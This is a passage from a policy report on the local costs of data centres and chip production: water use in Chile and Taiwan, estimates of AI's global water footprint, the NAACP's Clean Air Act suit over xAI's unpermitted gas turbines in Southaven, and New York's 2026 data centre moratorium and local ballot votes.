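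The published volumes come from weak sources. Camino Libre (2026), a small website, reports that Google has the right to extract 50 litres of water per second, which would be 1.6 billion litres a year. Gadget Review's *Chile's AI Data Centers Are Draining Ancient Wetlands Dry* says Google used 461 million litres in Chile in 2024, about 30% of the amount Camino Libre reports it is allowed. Vallejos estimated in 2022 that the district's four main data centres might together use 1.5 billion litres a year. Some operators need far less. Scala, which recirculates its cooling water at a site elsewhere in Santiago, has a well right of only 5.2 million litres a year.

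Pumping groundwater during a drought has plausibly made the wetland drier, but these figures are not enough to work out by how much. Estimating that would require a water balance that also counts the shortfall in rain and the pumping by farms, factories and housing. If the figures for Google's water right and its actual use are both correct, the company could more than triple its extraction without asking for a new right.

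President Gabriel Boric's government presented a national data centre plan late in its term. A specialist quoted by IPS News welcomed the plan's coordination of state institutions but feared the next government would start from scratch. Boric left office in March 2026, and large projects have continued since. Reuters' *Amazon's Chile Data Center Moves Ahead After Residents Lose Environmental Challenge* (2026) reports that residents opposed a site in northern Santiago because of a planned power line, but lost in court. Amazon, which plans to invest $4 billion in Chile, says the site will minimise its use of energy and water. The Cerrillos ruling has evidently not become a general barrier to data centres in the city.

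### Taiwan's drought of 2021

Taiwan's government had to choose directly between water users. Chip factories wash silicon wafers in very pure water many times during production, and the island relies on typhoons to fill its reservoirs. In 2020, for the first time in 56 years, no typhoon made landfall. Reservoirs fell below 5% of capacity, and more than a million households and businesses had to ration water, according to *Technical Report*, a United Nations University study of the drought (Narvaez, Janzen and colleagues, 2022).

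Taiwan's government began suspending irrigation in the south in January 2021. The cuts eventually reached more than 74,000 hectares of rice, according to Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Taiwan drought*. The Vibes reports that factories in some central and southern areas had to reduce their water use by up to 15%, but that officials exempted from rationing two Taichung science parks where much of the city's high-tech industry is based. TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, brought in water by truck. In March the economy minister said the drought had not affected the company so far, according to CENS's *Economic Ministry eases concerns over water shortages* (2021).

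Farmers received compensation, but The Japan Times (2021) quotes Chuang Cheng-deng, a rice grower near TSMC's home city of Hsinchu, who feared that customers would find other suppliers and leave him with years of low earnings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Diverts Water From Farmers to Chip Makers Amid Historic Drought*, a deputy director of the Water Resources Agency argued that putting farms first would have been "lose-lose", because the rice would have yielded poorly even with irrigation. Energy Connects' *Taiwan's Sudden Unraveling Masks a Serious Climate Problem* reports that Taiwan also had about eight months' supply of rice in storage.

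The volumes of water support the government's case more than the public debate did. TSMC used 156,000 tonnes (156 million litres) of water a day in 2019, Bangkok Post reports, or about 19 million tonnes over a four-month growing season. A rice crop needs very roughly a metre of water, or 10,000 tonnes per hectare, so the fields left without irrigation would have needed about 740 million tonnes. Shutting down every TSMC factory would therefore have saved less than 3% of the rice. Most of the irrigation water that the government withheld must have been for households and other users, or did not exist.

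Such a comparison does not settle who should bear the burden of a shortage. Michigan Public (2023) reported that rice farmers in southern Taiwan were in their third year without a crop and that the government was still paying them not to plant. TSMC was building a new factory in the same region.

During the drought, officials responded partly with new infrastructure: emergency wells, a desalination plant at Hsinchu and pipes that bring water there from neighbouring Taoyuan. TSMC began building a water recycling plant in 2021. The company also aims to use 30% less water per unit of production in 2030 than in 2010, but by 2019 it had achieved a cut of only 5.2%. Its total water use can still rise if output grows faster than efficiency.

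Taiwan also has older water problems. AmCham Taiwan's *Water Shortage Threatens Taiwan's Tech Industry Development* (2021) quotes a critic who blamed leaking pipes and reservoirs full of silt, and thought the government should have acted earlier. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says that Taiwan's water charges are the lowest in Asia, and that experts have long urged the government to raise them to discourage waste.

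La Niña, a natural Pacific weather pattern, contributed to this drought, and a single drought does not prove climate change. But droughts in Taiwan have become more severe over the past 50 years, though not more frequent, according to CWR's *Can TSMC & Taiwan Manage Water To Save Global Electronics?*. Water Politics also reports that President Lai Ching-te said the government had to run emergency centres for drought and flooding together, or in close succession, at least 19 times over eight years.

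The 2021 drought in Taiwan is evidence that the production of AI chips can withstand a limited water shortage. The government kept chip factories running by diverting water from farms. This method would fail if a drought lasted long enough to use up the water that could be diverted.

### Estimates of AI's water use

Company reports don't give enough information to calculate AI's water use. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) examined 11 large technology companies and found that none reported figures for AI separately. Only Meta disclosed how much water power stations consumed to generate its electricity, which was 72 billion litres in 2024, compared with 3 billion at its own sites.

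De Vries-Gao estimates that AI consumed between 313 and 765 billion litres of water in 2025. Both ends of the range imply about 3.8 litres per kWh, so the range reflects only uncertainty about how much electricity AI used. The true uncertainty is wider because the amount of water needed per kWh is also disputed.

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), gives a much larger figure for data centres of all kinds. It estimates that generating their electricity took 4.5 trillion litres of water in 2025 and will take 9.3 trillion in 2030. The IEA's figure for 2023 was 373 billion litres at power stations, plus 140 billion for cooling on site and 47 billion for making the hardware. Growth in electricity use between 2023 and 2025 cannot explain why the report's figure for electricity generation is twelve times the IEA's.

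Hydropower probably explains much of Aczel and colleagues' high total. The total works out at 10 litres per kWh, twice the upper end of the consumption figures Masanet gives for other common power stations. Reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation, and researchers disagree about how much of it to assign to electricity. Using one US dataset, Masanet shows that assigning all the evaporation to hydropower gives 84 litres per kWh. The figure falls to 4.3 litres if the analyst subtracts what the land would have lost without the dam and splits the rest between electricity and the reservoir's other uses, such as irrigation and flood control.

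Aczel and colleagues attribute about 20% of data centre electricity to AI. The same share of the water would be about 0.9 trillion litres, which is not far above the top of de Vries-Gao's range. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because Aczel and colleagues assume much more water per kWh, while de Vries-Gao's upper estimate assumes about twice as much electricity for AI.

Masanet illustrates the problem for US data centres in 2030 by combining the lowest and the highest assumptions from published work.

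| Assumption for 2030 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by computing equipment | 295 TWh | 612 TWh |
| Water consumed on site, per kWh of computing | 0.22 litres | 2.5 litres |
| Water consumed for power generation, per kWh of computing | 1.15 litres | 13.3 litres |
| Total water consumed | 0.4 trillion litres | 9.7 trillion litres |

The totals differ 24-fold, and differences in electricity use account for only a factor of two. The highest case is hard to defend for 2030 because it assumes that most servers still use air cooling with evaporative towers, and its figure for power generation is based on data from 1995 to 2000. The lowest case leaves out hydropower and assumes a rapid shift to liquid cooling, so it could well be too low.

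US voters who oppose data centres also complain about their water use, though The Independent notes that some experts find the concern exaggerated. Global totals strongly support those experts. People withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year, about 70% of it for farming. Even the 4.5 trillion litres that Aczel and colleagues attribute to data centres would be about 0.1% of the total. This compares water consumed with water withdrawn, which Masanet warns against. But crops also evaporate much of the water farmers withdraw, so data centres would still account for a very small share of global consumption.

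As with electricity, a small share of total water use can still have a serious local effect, such as the 60-centimetre fall in well levels projected at Cerrillos. To judge that risk, a regulator needs to know how much water each site consumes, which source it draws on and how much it takes in the hottest, driest weeks. Masanet finds that researchers have rarely estimated these peaks, and many large operators still do not publish water figures for individual sites.

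## Gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Southaven, Mississippi

In July 2025 a subsidiary of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acquired land in Southaven, Mississippi, for a gas-fired power plant. The plant supplies Colossus 2, an xAI data centre about a mile away across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. Many developers plan to generate power on site, but xAI had turbines running within months, without air permits. The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 to shut the turbines down until the company gets permits. The lawsuit directly tests whether pollution law can limit the compute available to a frontier AI developer.

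### Turbines on trailers

On 25 July 2025, before the turbines arrived, an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company would start with "temporary" gas turbines. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that these needed no air permit. It considered them mobile because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and temporary because each would be on site for less than 12 months. By the end of August xAI had 18 turbines in place, and by November all of them were powering the data centre, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

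Reports of the case give different numbers of turbines, mostly because xAI kept adding them. The NAACP counted 27 in December 2025 and 33 by 14 April 2026, the day it sued. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* took a figure of 57 from court filings in June, and Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, gave 69 in October. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) also cites the NAACP's lawyers as counting at least 35 at "the Colossus site", which probably means xAI's first data centre in Memphis.

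The first 27 turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts, enough for about 400,000 homes. An engineering analysis for the NAACP found that the 33 turbines on site in April could emit 2,508 US tons of nitrogen oxides, 837 tons of carbon monoxide and 236 tons of fine particles a year. Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form smog. Only the 14 smallest turbines had suitable equipment to reduce these emissions. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

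The NAACP says the plant was the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area even with 27 turbines. The next largest emitted 743 tons in its latest reporting year. This compares the xAI turbines' maximum potential emissions with another plant's actual emissions, so the real gap is smaller unless the turbines run at full power all year. The local air was already poor. The American Lung Association gave the counties on both sides of the state line an F for ozone in 2026, and Gizmodo notes that the Memphis region has some of the worst asthma rates in the country. Some residents have filed a separate class action over the noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their homes.

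### What the Clean Air Act requires

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards for outdoor air, and each state writes a plan to meet them. Once the EPA approves a state's plan, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source, which it defines as any building, structure, facility or installation that may emit a regulated pollutant. Mobile sources, such as cars and trucks, do not need a permit for each place they operate. Regulators control them mainly through standards for engines and fuel.

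A stationary source with large enough emissions also counts as "major" and needs a stricter permit. The owner must show through modelling that the plant will not push the area's air past the national standards. The plant must also meet limits based on the best available control technology. Regulators set these limits case by case, requiring the greatest reduction in emissions that the plant can achieve after considering cost, energy use and other environmental effects. They must do this before construction, when the owner can still choose different equipment. Separate rules for toxic pollutants require approval before anyone builds a new major source of them, and set limits and monitoring duties for some stationary turbines.

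xAI's subsidiary went through this process for the permanent turbines it plans to install at the same address. It received a permit in March 2026 for a fleet that would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about a sixth of what the 33 temporary turbines could emit. Even at that level, the company's own modelling showed effects up to 20 kilometres away that were large enough to count as significant in a permit review.

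Private citizens can enforce the Act in court. For some kinds of violation, they must first give the EPA, the state and the alleged polluter 60 days' notice. A judge can order the polluter to comply and impose civil penalties, nearly all of which go to the US Treasury. The government has one explicit way to block such a suit, which is to file its own enforcement case and pursue it diligently. It also has the right to join a citizen suit at any time, and the dispute over Southaven has largely been about what that right includes.

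### The NAACP's suit

The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 that it intended to sue, and it sued 60 days later. xAI added six turbines during those 60 days. On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. The court scheduled a hearing for 24 August.

The injunction is a much bigger threat to xAI than the penalties. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. A court could find several violations, but Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, puts the company's investment in data centres in the state at $20 billion. A developer spending that much could accept such fines as a cost of starting early. If xAI had to switch off the turbines, it would lose computing time that it could not recover later. According to a newspaper report quoted by Webull, xAI said in court papers that a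 shutdown would significantly disrupt its AI services.

On 15 June xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that its turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue on its members' behalf, and that only the executive branch may enforce federal law. Other companies have made the last argument, and the Supreme Court declined to hear two such cases in 2025.

### The national security defence

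The Justice Department moved to join the case on the same day, also seeking its dismissal. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, stresses that the government wanted to end the suit rather than argue about permits or bring claims of its own.

In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice relied on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". During Operation Epic Fury, part of the US war with Iran, Grok helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Limits on energy or spare computing capacity, including those the NAACP had requested, could severely affect many of the tools that military and civilian staff use.

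News reports differ on whether the Pentagon relies on three models or four because Stanley gave both numbers. Stanley described Grok as one of four leading proprietary models that can support national security work, and one of three that suit critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. Stanley added that the government version of Grok has features no other frontier model offers.

The declaration is better evidence that the military values Grok than that it needs these turbines. The department's memorandum does not state how much of Colossus 2's capacity the military uses, or whether xAI could run the government version elsewhere. Stanley is partly concerned about upgrades that xAI has yet to make. That concern may be reasonable, because training a better model can take a lot of computing, but it could justify almost any data centre that a military supplier wants to build. Losing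 some of xAI's capacity is also less dangerous because two or three other models are suitable, although replacing Grok during a war might be difficult.

Governor Reeves also warned, in a letter the department attached to its motion, that a shutdown would cause "immediate and substantial disruption" to the state's economy.

The government's legal theory did not depend on these reasons. The Clean Air Act allows the government to join a citizen suit, and the department argued that joining made it a plaintiff. Federal rules let a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. The department also argued that the Constitution gives the president control of law enforcement, including the choice to leave a violation alone, and that the court had no role in reviewing the government's reasons. On this theory, the government could end a citizen suit against any polluter, even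 if the case had no connection to AI or the military.

### The October rulings

Debra Brown, the chief federal district judge for northern Mississippi, rejected the government's theory on 19 October 2026. Brown allowed the government to join the case but not to end it. Brown wrote that Congress had meant people to be able to sue even when regulators decline to act, and had given the government a specific way to prevent a suit, which was to bring its own case and pursue it diligently. The EPA had not brought a case against xAI. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that Brown found the national security rationale irrelevant to the motion.

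In 1990 Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the head of the EPA take over a citizen's claim for penalties and end it. Judge Brown concluded from this only that some members at the time believed existing law did not give the government this power, though the rejection might also suggest that Congress did not want the government to have it.

On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own request for dismissal. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown accepted that the state had given xAI fair notice that it considered the turbines exempt, but held that the court did not have to follow the state's view. Brown also held that citizen suits do not take over the president's powers, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name and seek penalties that remedy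 harm to themselves.

The ruling on mobile sources removes a central part of xAI's defence, but Brown has not decided whether the company broke the law. The NAACP still has to prove its case, including the emissions that would make the plant a major source. xAI's reliance on the regulator's letter may also count in its favour if the court sets penalties.

### The appeal and the injunction

In August Brown had said in a telephone conference that she intended to refuse the dismissal. On 18 September, before she had issued a written order, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) records the government's argument that the delay amounted to a refusal, or "constructive denial". xAI told the court that the military relies on Grok for targeting. The Fifth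 Circuit refused to pause the case, and Brown later called the appeal premature because remarks in a conference are not a ruling.

On 23 October the government filed a new claim in Brown's court, asking her to declare that the suit cannot go on over its objection. Brown had rejected essentially the same argument four days earlier and seems unlikely to change her mind. But a formal judgment against the government could give it a firmer basis for another appeal.

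The Fifth Circuit may be more sympathetic to the federal government's opposition to the Southaven suit than its refusal to pause the case suggests. When it decided a citizen suit against ExxonMobil in 2024, eight dissenting judges warned that such suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven others disagreed, and one of their three main reasons was that the federal government supported that suit, whereas it opposes this one. The Justice Department is also preparing for the Supreme Court. It accepts that Brown had to follow a 2000 Supreme Court decision that penalties paid to the Treasury can remedy a private injury by deterring further violations, but it has reserved the right to argue on appeal that this decision was wrong.

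In late October, the court had still not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, more than five months after the motion and two months after the planned hearing date. Stanley's declaration could matter more to this request than it did to the government's motion. To win, the NAACP must show that it is likely to succeed in the case, that its members face irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favours them and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The rulings so far help the NAACP on the first point. A judge considering the last two may have to weigh asthma and heart disease in Southaven against the Pentagon's account of what it would lose.

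Delay in the court case favours xAI. The first turbines reached their 12-month limit in August 2026, and Lin reports that the state has let some of them run for another five months because the permanent turbines are late. In June xAI expected to finish the permanent plant early in 2027. If the court takes longer than that, there will be little left for an injunction to stop, and xAI will have powered its data centre throughout construction with turbines that never had air permits. It could still owe penalties, since under Mississippi's rules a later permit does not excuse building without one.

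### What a win would change

The NAACP's claims are about smog and toxic pollutants. A victory would achieve the suit's aim of cleaner air for people living nearby, but it might do almost nothing for the climate. Equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust does not remove carbon dioxide, and the permanent turbines will burn gas too. The first 27 turbines would emit about 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they ran at an average of 70% of capacity, assuming half a tonne per megawatt-hour.

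A win for the NAACP in its lawsuit over the turbines would do little for AI safety. The NAACP (2026) asks the court to stop the plant until xAI has permits, require pollution controls and impose penalties. A judge in an air pollution case has no basis for asking how xAI tests its models, although some legislators want to tie data centre construction to AI safety law. Once it met the air rules, xAI could restart the turbines and use them to power the training of any model.

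The suit could still slow xAI down. Losing 495 megawatts would be serious for any developer, and an injunction would cover the temporary turbines added since. But competitors with grid power or permitted plants would keep working, and some of xAI's customers might move to them. A delay of several months at one developer is unlikely to give governments much extra time to write rules for frontier models.

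The precedent may matter more for compute governance than the plant itself does. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes that nearly every major federal environmental law allows citizen suits. If Brown's rulings survive, a state regulator's approval will not protect a data centre developer from lawsuits by its neighbours. If the government wins on appeal, citizens will be able to sue only where the president does not object, so an administration that wants faster AI development could end any suit that slowed it. The military's reliance on Grok also gives the government a reason to resist other limits on xAI's compute, including any that a future AI safety regulator might propose.

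### The argument about veto points

James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees the case as one small part of a wider problem with building energy infrastructure, which he calls the "jurisdictional anticommons" in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (2026). A large project needs dozens of approvals from courts, agencies and several levels of government, and any one of these bodies can stop it by refusing approval or later changing its mind. As a result, a country is likely to build too little.

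Clean energy projects face this problem too. A power line that carries wind power between states needs approval from each state it crosses, and opponents can challenge it under federal laws on environmental review, endangered species and historic sites. The Trump administration ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms that already had permits. Coleman notes that renewable developers often wait years to connect to the grid, and that they abandon more than 80% of the projects before getting permission. The 80% figure is weaker evidence, because developers request connections for many speculative projects and drop some of them for commercial reasons.

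Coleman is concerned about veto points, but he does not endorse the government's theory. The Justice Department had compared its position to fraud cases that private citizens bring in the government's name, which the government can dismiss. Coleman points out that the fraud law expressly allows such dismissals and the Clean Air Act does not. Plaintiffs in the fraud cases also do not have to show that they were harmed themselves, so it makes more sense for the government to control those cases.

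The NAACP's lawyers reply that people outside government should be able to veto some projects. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) describes citizen suits as a backstop, and often a last resort, for communities whose regulators do not hold polluters to account. Coleman acknowledges this purpose and quotes the Supreme Court's statement that such suits let citizens act when the government "cannot or will not command compliance". Southaven fits that description because the state decided that xAI needed no permit and the EPA did nothing.

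The history of xAI's permit also suggests that Coleman's argument is stronger for power lines than for this plant. The company applied for a permit to install the permanent turbines on 22 August 2025, revised its application in January and received the permit on 11 March 2026. That took less than seven months, far less than the wait for a grid connection in many places. Seven months is a long time in the AI industry, but the permanent plant was still unfinished long after the permit arrived, so permitting was not the only cause of the delay.

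The government's theory would not reliably help clean energy either, because it would leave the other approvals in place and let each administration choose which citizen suits can continue. A president who favoured gas over wind could end a suit against a gas plant and allow one against a wind farm to proceed.

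## New York's pause on large data centres and the local votes of 2026

Southaven's neighbours had to sue because their state had let xAI run turbines without air permits. New York's government instead stopped processing permits. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in the United States. In November, voters in ten states decided on local limits, and opponents of data centres won almost all of the votes.

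### What the order stops

The order requires New York's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications to build or expand any data centre that uses, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. It covers discretionary permits, which officials can grant or refuse on their merits, including many permits for air pollution, water and wetlands. Developers can still get ministerial approvals, which the department gives to anyone who meets fixed conditions. According to the law firm Davis Polk's briefing *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a project that needs only a registration or coverage under an existing general permit can still proceed.

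Local permits also continue, as do applications the department judged complete before 14 July. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and lists Empire AI, a university computing consortium, as exempt. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) therefore overstated the order when it reported that no large data centres could be built in the state for up to a year.

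The 50-megawatt test counts neighbouring sites together, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing one campus into several smaller buildings. Smaller data centres in different towns might not be covered. The law firm Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can redesign a project to stay below the threshold.

Environmental permits are an indirect tool for the order's main purpose. According to Foley & Lardner, another law firm, the order's stated rationale is that everyday New Yorkers should not pay for grid upgrades that large users need. A data centre that draws power from the grid and water from the town may need few discretionary state permits, although it puts a heavy load on the grid. One that burns gas on site, as xAI does, needs less from the grid but is more likely to need a permit that the order delays.

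The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes a generic environmental impact statement, a review of a whole class of projects rather than one site. The statement must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the public can comment before it is final. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* adds that the order blocks environmental reviews of individual data centres during the pause.

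Hochul said the pause would last "up to one year", but the order has no end date. It requires a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and a white paper by 12 February 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that these deadlines belong to a separate proceeding on grid connections, so meeting them will not restart the permits. Developers and their lenders have to plan for an indefinite delay. However, a governor can withdraw an executive order much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

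The order may also be challenged. Davis Wright Tremaine lists several unsettled questions, including whether a governor can suspend permit processing in this way and whether developers who have already invested heavily have a right to continue. A statute would remove most of the doubt about the governor's authority.

### The legislature's bill

The legislature had already passed such a statute, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. It cleared both houses on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that the one-year pause was a compromise, since campaigners had asked for three years.

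| | Executive Order 62 | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centre | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| What stops | Discretionary environmental permits | All new approvals from the environment department, including registrations |
| Projects that can continue | Those with complete applications by 14 July 2026 | Those under construction when the law takes effect |
| End of the pause | Completion of the environmental review | One year after the law takes effect |
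| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Awaiting the governor's decision |

The New York State Senate's bill, the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), gives the environment department 18 months to finish a report on data centres' effects, but the moratorium ends after 12. The department could start issuing permits again six months before its findings are due. The order avoids this gap because its pause lasts as long as its review.

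Much of the bill would outlast the pause. Utilities would have to put large data centres in separate rate classes for electricity and water, so that other customers did not pay for serving them. Data centres of 5 megawatts or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. Renewable power bought under contract would count. The developer of a large site would also have to hold a public hearing and pay for local benefits such as heat pumps and better water systems.

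A member of Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said the order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued. According to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026), the bill had not yet reached the governor's desk on 2 December. If Hochul signs it that month, its one-year pause on permits for new sites of 20 megawatts or more would last until about December 2027, five months longer than the one-year pause she promised.

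### New York's weakened climate law

Seven weeks before the order, Hochul signed a budget that weakened New York's 2019 climate law. The law had required the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Regulators now have to write rules designed to achieve a 60% cut by 2040, as far as this is feasible and cost-effective. The law still requires an 85% cut by 2050.

Section 7(2), which requires state agencies to consider how a project that needs a permit would affect the emission targets, could still affect data centres a great deal. Barclay Damon's *Effective Immediately* (2026) notes that the budget left this section unchanged. It matters most after the pause, when the environment department resumes deciding on individual sites. The generic review can prepare for those decisions by estimating the sites' combined emissions. The order's list of topics for the review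 includes energy demand but not greenhouse gases, whereas the bill explicitly calls for information on data centres' emissions, both site by site and statewide.

The budget also changed how the state counts emissions. Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State’s Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) describes two changes that make gas look cleaner. New York used to count a tonne of methane, the main component of natural gas, as 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on its warming effect over 20 years. It now counts it as about 28 tonnes, based on 100 years. The state has also stopped counting emissions from producing and transporting gas elsewhere. If a well in Pennsylvania leaks a tonne of methane while supplying a data centre in New York, the state used to add 84 tonnes to its total and now adds nothing. It still counts emissions from imported electricity, including coal power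 that a data centre buys from another state.

Even under the new rules, the planned data centres could be a serious problem for the 2040 target. The order cites nearly 12 GW of data centre requests to the state's grid operator. If developers built all of them, ran them at 70% of capacity on average and powered them from modern gas plants, the emissions would be about 29 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Columbia Law School's figures for New York's emissions under the standard international method, which is close to the new one, imply a 2040 target of roughly 100 million tonnes. The data centres alone would take up almost 30% of that.

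Most of those sites will probably never be built, and some would use cleaner power. But the calculation shows why an agency that took section 7(2) seriously might require renewable energy for a permit. Binder and Nolette (2026) conclude in *The Impact of New York's 2026 Climate Law Retreat* that the environment department keeps significant discretion to enforce the law strongly. The department could also use that discretion to approve gas-powered sites.

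### Maine, Denmark and other states

Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the 18-month pause on 24 April 2026. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) reports that Mills supported a temporary pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a development at a former mill in the town of Jay. New York's order uses a general rule about complete applications to protect projects that are far enough along, so Hochul did not have to choose which towns to favour.

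Denmark has instead paused grid connections. Like Alberta's 1.2 GW cap, this pause can stop a project that already has its permits, which New York's order mostly doesn't do, but it doesn't affect a data centre that generates all its own power.

About a dozen US states considered proposals in 2026 to pause or ban data centres. Beveridge & Diamond mention a Texas moratorium of 3 August, pending a state audit, but list it among bans that states were considering or drafting, so it may have been only a proposal. A pause in Texas would matter far more than New York's because the Texas queue for grid connections, at more than 230 GW, is about 19 times as large.

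### The local votes

Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot on 3 November (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). The measures included bans, moratoriums and other restrictions on development. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections, counted 47 such measures in the year to 13 November, and voters chose to limit data centres in 46 of them. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) also lists four more for December.

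The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre for which the town council had approved land the year before. The mayor, who opposed the measure, said the result was not simply a verdict on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

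The industry won again on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two ordinances that let the town issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Residents had collected signatures to force the votes. Counting both Clarksville measures, opponents have won 46 of 49 votes this year, and two votes remain. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on banning data centres that would use 25 megawatts or more in total.

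This record probably exaggerates the opposition, because a town usually holds such a vote only after residents have organised to demand one. Places that welcome a data centre, or don't care, are rarely counted. But nearly three-quarters of Americans oppose building data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause*. With opposition that widespread, opponents would win most local votes even if the towns were chosen at random.

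### Why people object

Concern about electricity bills is the most consistent theme in New York. *New York lawmakers plan to OK one-year data center moratorium* (French, 2026) attributes the push for the bill to environmentalists' and Democratic legislators' concerns about rising electricity costs. *New York Moving One-Year Pause on Data Centers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes "election-wary" lawmakers whose constituents feared higher utility costs. NYPIRG, a public interest group that campaigned for the bill, put utility bills ahead of grid strain and environmental threats when it described residents' worries. At the signing, Hochul also raised land, noise and especially water.

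Campaigners care about climate change. *Gov Hochul* (2026), an appeal from the climate coalition NY Renews, presents the bill as one of three climate justice measures that the governor should sign. Assembly member Anna Kelles, who sponsored an earlier three-year moratorium, voted against the budget that weakened the climate law. She said the pause could "ameliorate some of the harm" from weakening the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Green Advocates Reckon With Climate Loss to Hochul*.

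Concern about the cost of living explains why the same governor and many of the same legislators weakened the climate law and paused data centres within two months. Climate concern can't explain both decisions. Hochul defended the climate changes partly by pointing to inflation, and the data centre order is meant to keep grid costs off household bills. Climate was probably a supporting reason for New York politicians to back the pause.

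Local objections are more varied. According to a report by the non-profit Western Organization of Resource Councils, which Greenwood cites, people in Harwood raised concerns about noise, water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and the loss of small-town character. Most of these concerns would remain if the data centre ran entirely on wind power. Global warming isn't on the list, but we can't tell from one town what moved voters in the other 40 contests.

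Distrust of technology companies is easy to find, but it differs from fear of advanced AI. In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, accused Big Tech of "writing their own rules" on data centres, meaning rules on energy, pollution and local impacts. NY Renews asks for protection from AI data centres and the billionaires who profit from them. Neither Gonzalez nor NY Renews asks for safety tests on models.

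The legal texts show the purpose of the New York measures better than the slogans do. The bill's definition of a data centre includes web hosting and support for video streaming, so a site that never ran an AI model could fall under the moratorium. The order lets a university consortium build AI capacity. A company that paid its full grid costs, bought renewable power and used little water would answer most of the stated objections, whatever model it trained there. AI safety campaigners may find allies among opponents of data centres, but the alliance could end once a developer offers lower bills.

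Opposition crosses party lines among voters. More than 60% of Republicans in the Gallup poll opposed local construction. Darrell West, a technology policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Inside Climate News that the worry is as widespread in rural areas as in cities. Legislators have proposed moratoriums in Georgia, South Dakota and Oklahoma, which all have Republican legislatures, though it takes only one legislator to introduce a proposal.

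The main organised resistance to New York's bill came from people with an economic stake in construction. The Business Council of New York State called the bill's requirements "expansive and unworkable", according to News From The States. The head of the state's pipe trades union objected only to the year-long freeze, because it would reduce the number of construction jobs.

### How much capacity the measures hold up

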